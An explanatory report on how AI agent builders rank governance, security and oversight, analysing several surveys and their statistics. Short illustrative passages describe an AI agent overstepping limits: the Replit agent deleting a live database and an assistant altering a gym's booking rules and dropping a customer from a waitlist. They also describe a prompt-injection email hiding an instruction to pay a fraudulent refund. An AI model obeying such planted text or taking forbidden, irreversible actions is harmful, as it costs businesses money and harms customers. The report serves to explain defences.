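# Why security, oversight and governance rank low among the priorities of people who build AI agents

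## What do governance, security and oversight mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is software in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) chooses and carries out steps to finish a task. It works through tools, such as databases it can search, mailboxes it can read and write, and code it can run. Companies use agents to answer customers, investigate software faults and prepare insurance paperwork. The people who design, program and run agents (builders, in this report) have to decide how much an agent may do, who watches it and who is responsible for its mistakes. Several surveys have asked builders what matters most in that work, and governance seldom comes first. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), only 3% of builders with agents in use ranked it as their top priority. The meaning of such a figure depends on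 what governance, security and oversight cover in a working system, and on how the survey question works.

### An agent that issues refunds

An online shop might give an agent its customer-service mailbox. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent's software sends the language model the email, the shop's instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request to use one of the tools, such as a lookup of the customer's account. The software runs the lookup and returns the result, which shows that the kettle cost £40 and arrived six days ago. Based on this record, the model requests a £40 refund, then writes the customer a reply.

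The agent moves money itself, whereas a chatbot built on the same model would only reply to the customer. If the chatbot wrongly said that refunds take a year, an employee could still correct the mistake before any money moved.

There is no agreed exact definition of an agent, and products differ greatly in how much they can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how much the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. The refund agent has a small action-space because it can only read emails, look up accounts, pay refunds and reply. It has considerable autonomy if the shop lets it judge each complaint on its merits. The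 shop could reduce that autonomy by making the agent follow a fixed procedure with the same tools. Or it could reduce the action-space by removing the refund tool and letting the agent still judge complaints, with an employee settling them.

### How the refund agent can fail

Suppose a customer who ordered a kettle and a toaster complains about the kettle, and the agent refunds both. Nobody attacked the agent and it had permission to pay refunds, but it made a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, gives one reason for such mistakes. Developers typically train language models to produce text that resembles what people rate highly, not to recognise when a question is beyond what the model knows. Builders usually discuss these accuracy failures under reliability, meaning consistently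 correct behaviour over time under real conditions. An agent that handles 2,000 emails a day and gets 99% right still mishandles 20 a day.

Security means protecting an agent, its data and its tools from manipulation, misuse and leaks. The refund agent's most obvious weakness is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. For example, a fraudster emails an ordinary-looking complaint with an extra line in white letters on a white background. In that line, the fraudster claims that the shop has approved a £400 refund for this account and tells the agent to pay it to a new card. An employee who opens the email won't see the line, but the model receives it along with the complaint. Trusted instructions and untrusted data both reach the model as text, and the attack works because the system has no clear separation between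 them, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) explains.

Filtering out anything that looks like an instruction would not solve this. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that says "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's requests. The refund agent is an awkward case because its job is to act on requests in strangers' emails. Chang and colleagues note that blocking untrusted text altogether can also remove information the task needs.

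The Forum, an association of large AI developers, uses a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta" to judge when an agent is especially likely to leak private data. The risk rises sharply when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The refund agent has all three. Removing any one of them makes it much harder to steal customer records, but the £400 fraud needs only a hostile email and a refund tool.

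Now suppose the false refunds go out overnight. The payment system shows only a daily total, so the first person to notice is a bookkeeper at the end of the month, and she can stop the agent only by phoning the supplier. This is a failure of oversight, which is people's ability to see what an agent does, approve or refuse its actions, and stop it. Agents are harder to oversee than ordinary software. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, they can work faster than people can monitor them, and they may call tools that the organisation doesn't monitor.

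The bookkeeper then asks who set the limit on refunds. Nobody did, because the builders assumed finance would and finance assumed the supplier had. Governance covers the rules, roles and records that determine what an agent may do, who answers for it and how people can explain its decisions. IMDA suggests how a company might divide this work: leaders decide the permitted uses; product teams build, test and monitor the agent; security staff set the baseline protections and probe for weaknesses; and users report problems. Any of these people in the shop could have set the refund limit in a minute, but nobody had been given the job.

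A single bad refund can involve all of these failures, and their remedies overlap. Requiring an employee to approve every refund above £100 catches both mistakes and fraud. A builder who adds this rule only for accuracy also improves security, even without ranking it highly.

### What the usual controls prevent and cost

A control is a specific technical or procedural measure that limits, checks or records an agent's actions.

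Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The shop could let the refund tool pay only to the card that made the purchase, and never more than the price of the order. The white-text email then achieves very little, because the tool rejects the £400 payment even if the model attempts it. IMDA advises builders to put such limits into the tool itself rather than the model's written instructions, which an attacker may get round. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a narrower scope may make an agent less useful. A customer whose card has expired must wait for a human, and somebody has to revise the permissions whenever the task changes. In the cyber agencies' cautionary example, the owners of a procurement agent gave it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts because they wanted less friction.

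A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's actions cannot affect live systems. The shop can test its agent there on a copy of the order database with imaginary money. This protects real customers as long as the sandbox is as isolated as people think it is. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox with too wide a boundary, which let the agent write to production systems during a development task. Tight sandboxes, however, get in the way of work, and a refund agent has to leave its sandbox to issue real refunds. Wang and colleagues describe the network-isolated container of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as safe but obstructive. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, redesigned how it connects coding agents to outside tools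 partly because the development containers it first required were putting developers off.

Human approval means that a person must agree before the agent takes certain actions, usually expensive or irreversible ones. It takes staff time and adds latency, the time between a request and the agent's result. If 200 refunds a day need approval and each takes two minutes to check, the shop's staff spend nearly seven hours a day on checks. Reviewers' attention is also limited. Wang and colleagues note that a single programming task can trigger dozens of approval prompts. They compare this to browser security warnings, more than 90% of which users click through without reading. People who approve everything provide what the Forum calls an "illusion of oversight". IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they answer, since very few rejections or very fast answers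 may indicate rubber-stamping.

One way to ration that attention is to sort actions by risk. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored every type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

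Action logging records what the agent read, which tools it called and what happened. A log doesn't stop anything on its own, but it lets the shop find the false refunds in an hour instead of a month and work out which email caused them. Builders use the broader term observability for logs and traces that let a team see each step an agent took. Agents produce a lot of this data, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that much of it is repetitive or loosely structured, which makes useful signals hard to extract. The shop pays for storage and for somebody's time to read the logs, and it also has a second store of customer data to protect.

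Before release, a team can run evaluations, which test an agent's outputs or actions against a standard. For the refund agent, this means a set of emails, some of them fraudulent, for which the right answers are known. The agent can respond differently to the same email, so IMDA recommends running tests repeatedly. It also recommends testing the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer. An agent that pays the right refund after looking up the wrong customer's account would pass a test of results alone. Good test sets take a long time to make. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling data because their fields had no public data.

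Finally, someone needs a way to switch the agent off. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its standard for agents in government, asks for kill switches together with rollback, which restores the last known safe state. Rollback matters because stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a case that ABC News reported on 10 August, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse that. An off switch is easy to install, but a shop that switches off its refund agent needs staff who can still process refunds by hand. IMDA warns that staff lose such skills as agents take over routine work.

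### How surveys ask about priorities

Pan and colleagues asked respondents to drag five categories into order "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment". The 3% for governance is the share who placed that category first, so it does not show how the other respondents ranked it. If ten builders all put accuracy first and security second, accuracy would score 100% and security zero.

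If the same ten builders answered a select-all question, which lets respondents tick any number of items, both topics could score 100%. Percentages from such questions can add up to far more than 100. When Pan and colleagues asked why people build agents, 80% ticked higher productivity and 72% ticked fewer hours of human work. Respondents can tick one item without giving up another, so a high score shows that many people recognise a concern, but not that they would sacrifice anything for it. Single-choice questions allow only one answer, so they show how many people put each item first but not how they would order the rest. Some surveys use rating scales instead. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports 80 valid responses from builders of software-engineering agents, who rated statements about challenges from 1 to 5. A respondent could give every statement a 5.

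The options a survey offers also shape its answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit an agent, cautions against comparing its survey directly with its interviews, because survey respondents chose from predefined options. Pan and colleagues' category "Transparency and Governance" covers explainability, bias and accountability. Privacy is in a second category, with regulation and user trust. Security is in a third, "System Integration and Validation", with testing and connections to older systems, so a builder who worried most about prompt injection would have had to rank that category first to express it.

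Security's ranking also depends on how the question is worded. The builder of the refund agent may say security is most important, since a leak of customer accounts could put the company out of business. She may name accuracy as her biggest challenge, because she spends her weeks on misread complaints, whereas setting the cap on refunds took an afternoon. The barrier to deployment could be a contract that the legal department hasn't signed. All three answers can be true at once. A low score for security as a challenge might mean that she has dealt with it or that she has never examined it.

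Researchers do not always distinguish these meanings when they publish results. Pan and colleagues asked respondents about importance, but report the answers under top deployment challenges, as evidence that reliability is the main bottleneck.

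## How low did governance rank among builders with agents in use?

"Transparency and Governance" took the fewest first places among the five categories that Pan and colleagues asked builders to rank. Only 3% of builders with deployed agents (agents in production or in a pilot with real users) ranked it first, compared with 38% for "Core Technical Performance", which covers whether an agent works correctly, quickly and at scale. Only 29 of these builders answered the question, so the 3% was almost certainly one person (1 out of 29 is 3.4%).

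### From 306 responses to 29 answers

Researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, IBM Research and Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, ran the survey from 28 July to 29 October 2025. They had started interviewing teams in April and wrote the 47 survey questions partly to check whether what they heard in interviews held more widely. By November they also had 20 case studies.

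Pan and colleagues spread the questionnaire through conferences about agents, online courses, and professional networks on LinkedIn, Discord and X. The project's website, Production Agents Survey, describes the aim as understanding "the key technical challenges" of agents in industry. On 5 August the team invited people to take part at a San Francisco meetup, which drew more than 350 developers and researchers according to the website's *Events & Workshops* page. People who spend an evening on talks about agents in production probably know the work first-hand, but they are also more likely than a bank's compliance officer to see it as an engineering problem. Most of the 108 respondents who gave their role had technical jobs, many as software or machine-learning engineers. The team acknowledges that the sample probably leans towards people in its own professional networks.

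Pan and colleagues collected 306 valid responses, each describing one agent. The instructions encouraged people to fill in the form again for any other agent they knew well, so fewer than 306 people may have taken part. The team then kept only the 86 responses about deployed agents. Of the 220 they excluded, roughly 195 didn't state what stage the agent had reached, a question only 111 responses answered. The other 25 or so described agents that were still in development, had been retired or were never meant for use.

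Respondents could skip almost any question. After the core questions, a screen asked whether they wanted to answer more, and the ranking question came second in this optional part. The number of answers about deployed agents fell steadily along the way:

| Question | Answers about deployed agents |
|---|---|
| Why build the agent? (core) | 66 |
| How many steps can it take before a person must step in? (core) | 60 |
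| What is the longest acceptable wait for a result? (core) | 53 |
| How do you check the quality of its output? (optional) | 31 |
| Which categories matter most? (optional) | 29 |
| How much of a problem is latency? (optional) | 27 |

The ranking therefore covers about a third of the deployed agents and a tenth of all responses. Respondents who continued the survey may have had more time, more interest in research or more problems to report, and it is hard to guess how this affected their ranking.

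Keeping only deployed agents has a more predictable effect. If a legal department stopped an agent before its pilot, that agent's builder is not among the 86. Builders whose biggest obstacle was accountability are therefore the most likely to be missing. The filter makes sense for a study of how working agents get built, but it makes the study a poor guide to what stops other agents from being deployed.

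A shortage of regulated businesses does not seem to explain the low figure for governance. Of the 69 deployed agents whose field respondents described, 44% were used in finance and banking, though an agent could count under several fields. The mix could differ among the smaller group of 29 who did the ranking.

### What the builders put in order

Respondents ranked the five categories by their importance for "ongoing development and production deployment". Each category came with a list of topics, and respondents could hover over or click an icon to see a short definition of each topic.

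| Category | Topics listed under it | First places out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Core technical performance | Robustness and reliability; scalability; real-time responsiveness; resource constraints | 11 (37.9%) |
| Data and model integrity | Data quality and availability; changes over time in the data or the task; versioning and reproducibility | 5 to 7 |
| System integration and validation | Connections to older systems; testing and validation; security and resistance to attack | 5 to 7 |
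| Compliance and user trust | Privacy and data protection; user trust and adoption; regulatory compliance | 5 (17.2%) |
| Transparency and governance | Explainability; bias and fairness; accountability and responsibility | 1 (3.4%) |

The counts in the table are inferred from percentages. Eleven, five and one are the only whole numbers out of 29 that match the three percentages shown, which leaves twelve first places for the other two categories. Pan and colleagues report that compliance and user trust came fourth. That category had five first places, so the other two must each have had between five and seven.

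### How much of the gap could be chance?

If one more builder had put governance first, its share would have doubled to 7%. A Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples, gives a sense of how far such small numbers can be trusted. It contains the shares among all similar builders that would make the survey's result unsurprising. If a share *s* of *n* respondents chose a category, these are the values of *p* that differ from *s* by at most 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

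The 29 answers give approximate 95% intervals of 23% to 56% for core technical performance, 8% to 35% for compliance and user trust, and 1% to 17% for transparency and governance. Governance received only one vote, but the share of all such builders who would put it first could still be as high as 17%. If it were, a group of 29 would contain five of them on average, but about three groups in a hundred would contain one or none, and the survey could have been one of those groups.

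The gap between core technical performance and governance remains despite this uncertainty, since their intervals do not overlap. Of the 12 builders who put one of these two categories first, 11 chose core technical performance and one chose governance. If the two were equally popular, a split this uneven would occur about six times in a thousand. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the highest and lowest of five categories will always look far apart to someone who picks them out after seeing the results.

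The evidence for the other gaps is much weaker. Compliance led governance by five responses to one, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time if both were equally likely to be chosen. For the eleven-to-five split between core technical performance and compliance, the figure is 21%. The survey is good evidence that few builders of this kind put transparency and governance first, but it can't establish that compliance matters more to them than governance, or even that technical performance matters more than compliance.

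The 29 builders were volunteers from conferences, courses and social media, but these calculations treat them as a random sample from a larger population of builders. The real uncertainty is therefore greater than the intervals show.

### What falls outside the governance category

The 3% doesn't cover security, which falls under system integration and validation. Between five and seven builders ranked that category first, but the ranking doesn't show how many of them were thinking of security rather than, for example, connecting the agent to a 20-year-old payroll system.

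Pan and colleagues nevertheless write that security and privacy "consistently rank as secondary concerns" in their survey and interviews. Their survey evidence is that compliance and user trust ranked fourth, but that category includes privacy and not security. The ranking therefore doesn't support their claim about security, though the interviews may well do so. In the paper's introduction, they list security among the "critical challenges" after reliability.

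Governance is also split across three categories. Accountability falls under transparency and governance, regulation under compliance and user trust, and keeping track of models, data and configurations for later audits under data and model integrity. A builder at a bank who worried most about the regulator would have ranked compliance first, and one who wanted a proper audit trail might have chosen data and model integrity, so neither would have been counted in the 3%.

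Six of the 29 builders, or 21%, put either governance or compliance first, with an interval of 10% to 38%. Eleven put core technical performance first, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. On this broader definition, the survey does not clearly show that governance ranks below technical performance. The very low figure applies to explainability, fairness and accountability.

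Core technical performance has the opposite problem, because it combines concerns that builders may want to trade against each other. Its four topics include reliability and real-time responsiveness, which is about latency. A builder who most wanted a faster agent and one who most wanted a more accurate agent would both have put this category first. Pan and colleagues treat its lead as evidence that reliability is the top challenge. Their interviews support that plausible reading, but the ranking alone can't show which of the four topics people had in mind.

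Money does not appear in any category. The nearest topic is resource constraints, which the questionnaire defines as managing computing power, memory and energy efficiently. That would cover some of the cost of running an agent, but not the cost of developing it or the wages of people who check its work. A builder with a tight budget therefore had no obvious place to say so.

A low rank may reflect perceived difficulty as well as importance. Pan and colleagues asked about importance, but they label first place "most challenging" and fifth place "least challenging" when they present the answers. Respondents may also have confused the two, since the words "ongoing development" could have made them think of unfinished work. If so, a low rank partly reflects what builders expect to spend their time on next.

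### Latency and running costs

The ranking combines latency with reliability, but Pan and colleagues also asked separately how far an agent's response time caused problems for deployment. Of the 27 builders with deployed agents who answered, 16 (59.3%) said latency was a marginal problem but good enough for deployment. Four (14.8%, 95% interval 6% to 32%) chose the most serious option.

Pan and colleagues describe those four agents as facing a critical deployment blocker, but the option their builders chose covered both systems that could not be deployed until they became faster and systems for which speed would be the highest priority after deployment. Since all four agents were already in production or in a pilot, at least some of their builders probably meant the second.

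The distribution hardly changed when Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, which raised the number of answers to 46. This makes it less likely that the sample of deployed agents was skewed because agents with severe latency problems never reach deployment.

Builders also seemed to accept long waits. Of 53 respondents, 66% allowed an agent minutes or longer to deliver a result, while 17% had not set a limit. The interviews help explain why, as many of the agents replaced work that had taken a person hours or had sat in a queue because nobody was free to do it. Interviewees said an agent taking five minutes was still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague. Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background, such as one that prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. Some teams ran requests in batches, hourly or overnight.

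Latency matters much more when someone is waiting on a call. Two of the interviewed teams built voice agents, and Pan and colleagues describe latency as the primary challenge for these agents. A pause that nobody would notice in an overnight report is awkward in a conversation. One of the teams working to reduce delays built a database of common requests and their corresponding actions. The agent could reuse these actions for similar requests instead of working out a new plan, which made it many times faster.

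Interviews gave similar evidence on running costs. Teams reported that running an agent cost a negligible amount compared with the experts whose work it supported, such as medical professionals and senior engineers. They therefore tended to test the most powerful models they could get and pick whichever did the job best, even if it was expensive. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed commercial models.

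Some teams with a high volume of work were exceptions. One needed an agent to maintain software infrastructure continuously and found that a commercial model would cost too much at that scale, so it adapted an open model and ran it on processors the company already owned. Another team sent simple subtasks to smaller, cheaper models and used a more powerful one only for harder reasoning.

We can't tell from these interviews how builders weigh money against governance. Cost against benefit was ninth of the interviewers' eleven groups of topics, and was among the last ones, which they covered only if there was time. Also, the expense that teams called negligible was that of running the agent, which leaves out the staff time that oversight takes. If a senior engineer has to approve every change an agent proposes, the company is still paying for the expensive labour that made the agent look cheap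 by comparison.

The builders ranked a category of technical concerns above a category that included explainability, fairness and accountability, so the study doesn't show that they ranked governance below latency or cost specifically. Most of those who answered the latency question found the delays acceptable, and most interviewed teams weren't very concerned about the price of the model. The most likely reason the technical category ranked higher is that builders were concerned with making agents behave correctly and consistently, although no survey question compared that concern directly with governance.

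### What changed between the two versions

The paper first appeared in December 2025 and was revised for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The main percentages in the ranking stayed the same. However, Pan and colleagues first attributed the ranking to respondents "at all agent stages", which would include people with prototypes, while in the final version they attribute it to builders of deployed agents.

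The two abstracts also describe the overall sample differently. The paper's abstract refers to 306 practitioners. The one that Pan and colleagues supplied for the conference website refers to 86 practitioners with deployed systems, which is closer to the group behind most of the main results. Neither figure is the number of people who answered the ranking question, which was 29.

The first version also contained two counts that are hard to reconcile with the percentages. According to its text, 16 respondents ranked core technical performance first. Sixteen out of 29 would be 55%, well above the reported 37.9%. The count may have come from the full sample, which included prototypes. Other optional questions drew 43 to 47 answers in that sample, and 16 would be 34% to 37% of those. The final text gives only the percentage.

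In the other count, respondents ranked governance fifth, or last, 14 times, more often than in any other position. That would be nearly half of 29 answers, or about a third if the count came from the full sample. Either way, it suggests that many builders put governance near the bottom, which the 3% can't show. The final text leaves this number out too.

In its place, Pan and colleagues added a warning that the low-ranked categories, such as compliance and governance, were lower priorities relative to the others, "rather than challenges that are fully resolved or unimportant". In the corresponding caption of the first version, they had concluded only that core technical performance was the main source of friction. The warning is sound, because a respondent who ranks five categories must put one last even if they consider all of them essential.

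Both versions also state that practitioners recognise the long-term importance of governance. The ranking question could not have measured that, because it recorded only the order of the categories.

In the optional part of the survey, 69% of 29 respondents with deployed agents said their system retrieved confidential or otherwise restricted data, which suggests that a security failure could have done real harm for many of these builders. Pan and colleagues connect the low ranking of security and privacy to how companies used the agents, often for their own employees and under human supervision. Several of the teams they interviewed had also restricted what their agents could do, for example by letting them read live systems but not change them.

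## Why do some surveys put security last and others first?

Only 3% of builders in Pan and colleagues' survey ranked governance first, but security ranks first in some other surveys. In DataRobot's *Unmet AI Needs* (2026), 73% of respondents named security risks as a barrier, more than named any other. Security also ranked first in Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report*, with 40%. Respondents to LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, however, most often named quality, followed by latency. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), the leading concerns were cost, latency and reliability.

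Two surveys of technology leaders fall in between. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, produced with the research firm Material, the most common answer was integration with existing systems. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to other systems, puts security and compliance at 40% in the same survey. In a Confluent survey covered by Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems*, governance, risk and compliance came fourth, but only four percentage points behind the most common answer, a lack of skills and readiness.

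All six sponsors sell something to companies that use agents. DataRobot sells a platform for building and managing them, and LangChain sells tools for building, tracing and testing them. Cleanlab's software checks AI output for errors. Docker's software packages programs in containers, which run separately from the rest of a computer. Anthropic develops the Claude language models, and Confluent's software moves live data between systems.

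| Sponsor | Date | Respondents | Answers per person | Accuracy or quality | Latency | Cost | Security or governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Nov–Dec 2025 | 1,340 engineers, product managers and executives | Apparently one | 32%, first | 20%, second | Below latency | Below latency overall; 24.9% and second in firms above 2,000 staff |
| Cleanlab | Aug 2025 | 95 leaders with agents serving real users | Top challenges | Leads, with latency, for busy agents | Leads, with reliability, for busy agents | First in small deployments | Not a leading concern |
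| Docker | Undated | 805 people who choose or influence IT purchases | Several | Not listed | Not listed | 35%, second | 40%, first |
| DataRobot | Jan 2026 | 413 people responsible for developing agents | Several | Not listed | Not listed | 43%, third | 73%, first |
| Anthropic with Material | Late 2025 | Over 500 US technical leaders | Several | Not listed | Not listed | 43%, second | 40%, fourth |
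| Confluent | 2026 | 4,625 IT leaders in 14 countries | Several | 68%, second | Not listed | Not listed | 65%, fourth |

The percentages in each of the last four surveys add up to well over 100, so respondents could evidently give several answers. "Not listed" means the published results don't include the concern among the main barriers. In the last column, the figures from Docker and Anthropic combine security with compliance, while Confluent's category is governance, risk and compliance.

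The surveys differ in how questions were asked, who answered them, how large the respondents' employers were and what the sponsor sells. Any of these differences could raise or lower security's ranking.

### Performance first: LangChain and Cleanlab

In LangChain's public survey, which ran from 18 November to 2 December 2025, 57% of respondents had agents in production and another 30% were developing agents they planned to deploy. LangChain describes quality as the "primary blocker" for about a third of respondents, which suggests that each person could choose only one blocker.

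Quality here covers accuracy, relevance and consistency, as well as an agent's ability to follow a company's brand or policy guidelines. A refund agent that ignored the shop's refund policy would have a quality problem, although setting that policy is governance. Some of the 32% may have been thinking of broken rules rather than wrong answers.

Cost used to rank higher. In LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024), a survey of similar size, 45.8% of respondents in small companies named quality as a primary concern and 22.4% named cost, the next most common answer. By late 2025, latency ranked second across the whole sample, and LangChain reported that fewer people named cost than in previous years, which it attributed to cheaper models and better efficiency. A change in the sample probably doesn't explain the decline, since about half the respondents in both surveys worked at firms with fewer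 than 100 staff.

Cost is still a concern, though. Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) covers 554 engineers and managers who already used agents. Managing costs was their third-biggest obstacle to using agents more, and 79.8% said the cost of computing and tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) limited them. In DataRobot's survey, 72% had paid more than expected to operate agents, and 71% said running them cost more than developing them. LangChain asked what stood in the way of putting agents into production, and most operating costs come after that point.

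Cleanlab started with 1,837 respondents and kept only the 95 whose agents were already working with real users, excluding pilots. Cost was the top concern for small deployments, while latency and reliability were the main concerns for agents with heavy traffic. Reliability may matter more as traffic grows because the same error rate produces more mistakes. A refund agent that mishandles 1% of its emails makes 20 mistakes a day if it handles 2,000 emails daily, but only one every five days if it handles 20.

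Only 5% of the leaders, or about five people, named accurate tool calling as a top technical challenge. Curtis Northcutt, Cleanlab's chief executive, infers that most companies have not got far enough to worry about it. But the figure would also be low if tool calls usually worked.

### What Docker means by a "#1 challenge"

Docker reports that 40% of respondents "cite security as the #1 challenge" in scaling agents, but this is the share who chose security as a barrier, not the share who ranked it first. The top five barriers were security and compliance (40%), cost or limited resources (35%), technical complexity (33%), a lack of skilled staff (32%) and unclear business value (31%). These percentages add up to 171, so respondents chose at least 1.7 barriers on average.

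Security was therefore first in the sense that more people chose it than any other barrier. The share who considered it their biggest challenge could be anywhere from zero to 40%. It would be zero if everyone who chose security also chose something they thought was worse.

Elsewhere in the report, Docker similarly calls coordinating many components the "#1 challenge in building agents", with 48% naming it as their top challenge. The security of tools is the top concern for 45%. Security is also the "single biggest barrier" to sharing agents between teams for a third of respondents, but the percentages for the five barriers add up to 142%. These results seem to come from separate questions, each with its own top answer, and do not show whether respondents worried more about security or coordination.

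DataRobot reports that 61% of respondents expect governance to be the biggest challenge when they run more than 100 agents. But the percentages for the four challenges in that chart add up to 190%, which suggests that respondents could choose more than one.

### How the same people can put security first and last

Suppose 100 builders each ranked five concerns. The numbers below are invented, although 73 and 3 match the percentages from DataRobot and from Pan and colleagues.

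| Concern | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | In top three | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 70 | 2.40 |
| Integration | 20 | 16 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 56 | 3.10 |
| Latency | 17 | 12 | 20 | 26 | 25 | 49 | 3.30 |
| Cost | 15 | 17 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 52 | 3.25 |
| Security | 3 | 40 | 30 | 13 | 14 | 73 | 2.95 |

In a hypothetical survey, a researcher asks builders to rank their concerns and reports only their first choices. Security comes last, with 3%. Another researcher asks the same builders to tick everything that concerns them, and each ticks their top three. Security now comes first with 73%, just ahead of accuracy with 70%. If a third researcher reports the average position of each concern in the ranking, security comes second, behind accuracy.

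The builders held the same views each time, but each question recorded only part of them. Seventy of the 73 who ticked security on the select-all question considered something else more important, which their answers couldn't show. The ranking didn't count the 40 times security came second.

The example shows that the question can produce a reversal this large, but not that it did so in these surveys. Temporal's results give a milder case from real respondents. Four in five said cost limited their use of agents, yet tracking state (recording how far a task has got) and debugging both ranked above cost as obstacles.

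Answer options seem to have had a larger effect in the *Developer Survey 2026* by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share of respondents with some trust in AI output rose from 31% to 87% in a year. The 87% includes 48% who chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and 16% who trusted it only for low-risk work. Just 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. A developer who distrusted AI in 2025 could have chosen the "easily verify" option in 2026 without changing her mind.

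General attitudes to AI tools hardly changed over the same period. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share with a positive view at 59.7% in 2025, and the figure for 2026 was 62%. Trust may have grown more, since people can learn when to rely on a tool they have never much liked. But most of the 56-point jump probably comes from the new answer options. Stack Overflow also notes that a neutral option added in 2025 redistributed that year's answers about trust.

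There is a rough way to adjust the agent surveys for the number of answers people gave. It divides security's percentage by the total for all the barriers in the published list:

| Survey | Security or governance | Total for all listed barriers | Share of answers | Share if answers were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 40% | 171% | 23% | 20% |
| DataRobot | 73% | 284% | 26% | 17% |
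| Anthropic with Material | 40% | 210% | 19% | 20% |
| Confluent | 65% | 268% | 24% | 25% |

The original figures range from 40% to 73%, and the adjusted ones from 19% to 26%. The adjusted figures are close to the 24.9% of respondents at large firms who named security in LangChain's survey. Security stands out clearly only in DataRobot's survey. The method treats every answer as equally important and leaves out barriers missing from the published lists, so it can't show how many people would have put security first. But it suggests that much of the difference between 40% and 73% reflects how many boxes people ticked.

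A survey's ranking also depends on the options it offers. Accuracy and latency are missing from the main barriers published by Docker, DataRobot and Anthropic, either because respondents could not choose them or because too few did. If accuracy was not an option, we can't tell from security's lead over cost and complexity whether respondents would also put it ahead of accuracy.

Confluent's survey did list the reliability of language models as an option, and 68% chose it, while 65% chose governance, risk and compliance. With 4,625 respondents, the three-point gap is probably not due to chance, but it is too small to suggest that IT leaders would readily sacrifice one for the other. Quality had a much clearer lead over security in LangChain's survey.

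One older survey does put security ahead of performance issues. Architecture & Governance's *New Research Uncovers Top Challenges in Enterprise AI Agent Adoption* describes research for Tray.ai, which sells software for integrating business systems. The survey covered 1,045 technology professionals in US organisations with at least 1,000 staff, when companies were still forecasting what agents would do by 2025. Respondents could again choose several challenges, and security was the most common.

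### Do builders and managers answer differently?

The surveys do not fit well with the idea that builders put performance first and executives put security first. Security led in Docker's survey, where two-thirds of respondents worked in application development or DevOps, which covers the delivery and running of software. It also led in DataRobot's, where practitioners made up 62% of the sample. The technology leaders who answered Anthropic's and Confluent's surveys put security, or governance, fourth.

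Tray.ai's survey allows a more direct comparison because practitioners and leaders answered the same question. Of the 261 practitioners, who included developers, software engineers and architects, 62% named security as a challenge, compared with 53% of the 784 people in leadership roles, from team leads to top executives. Practitioners also named data governance more often (49% compared with 40%). If both groups were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the nine-point gap on security would be roughly 2 to 16 points. In these large firms, practitioners were, if anything, more concerned about security than leaders were.

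Job labels can be misleading, however. Docker surveyed only people who chose software for their employer or influenced the choice, so the developers in its sample may not have been typical. Its report calls the respondents "technical practitioners" in the executive summary and "IT decision-makers and purchase influencers" in the appendix. Docker's follow-up paper, *The Security Gap in Agents*, calls the same people "global leaders", which obscures the fact that two-thirds of them had hands-on roles.

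The research and consulting firm Forrester reports in *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) that 49% of security decision-makers, who might be expected to worry most about security, named agentic AI as a concern. Forrester separately writes that the reasons companies fail to expand their use of agents "start with money". The two statements are compatible because the first is about what worries security staff and the second is about what holds back whole companies. For example, a finance director can refuse to fund an agent before the security team has looked at it.

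How far respondents have got with agents may affect where they rank security more than their job titles do. The share with agents in production varies widely between samples. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) lists estimates ranging from 57.3%, in LangChain's survey, to 2%, from the consultancy Capgemini, which counted only use at scale. Docker reports 60%, but warns that this may look high because it sought out people likely to work with new technology.

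People trying to get an agent approved face different problems from people who already run one. Docker found a small difference of this kind among organisations using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Security and compliance concerns affected 46% of those at an early stage, compared with 41% overall.

DataRobot's results show a larger contrast, although DataRobot did not design its questions to test this. The 73% figure is about barriers to delivering mission-critical agents, where a company has almost no tolerance for failure. Only 34% of respondents expected to have such agents deployed by the end of 2026, so for many of the others, security was a barrier to something they had not yet done.

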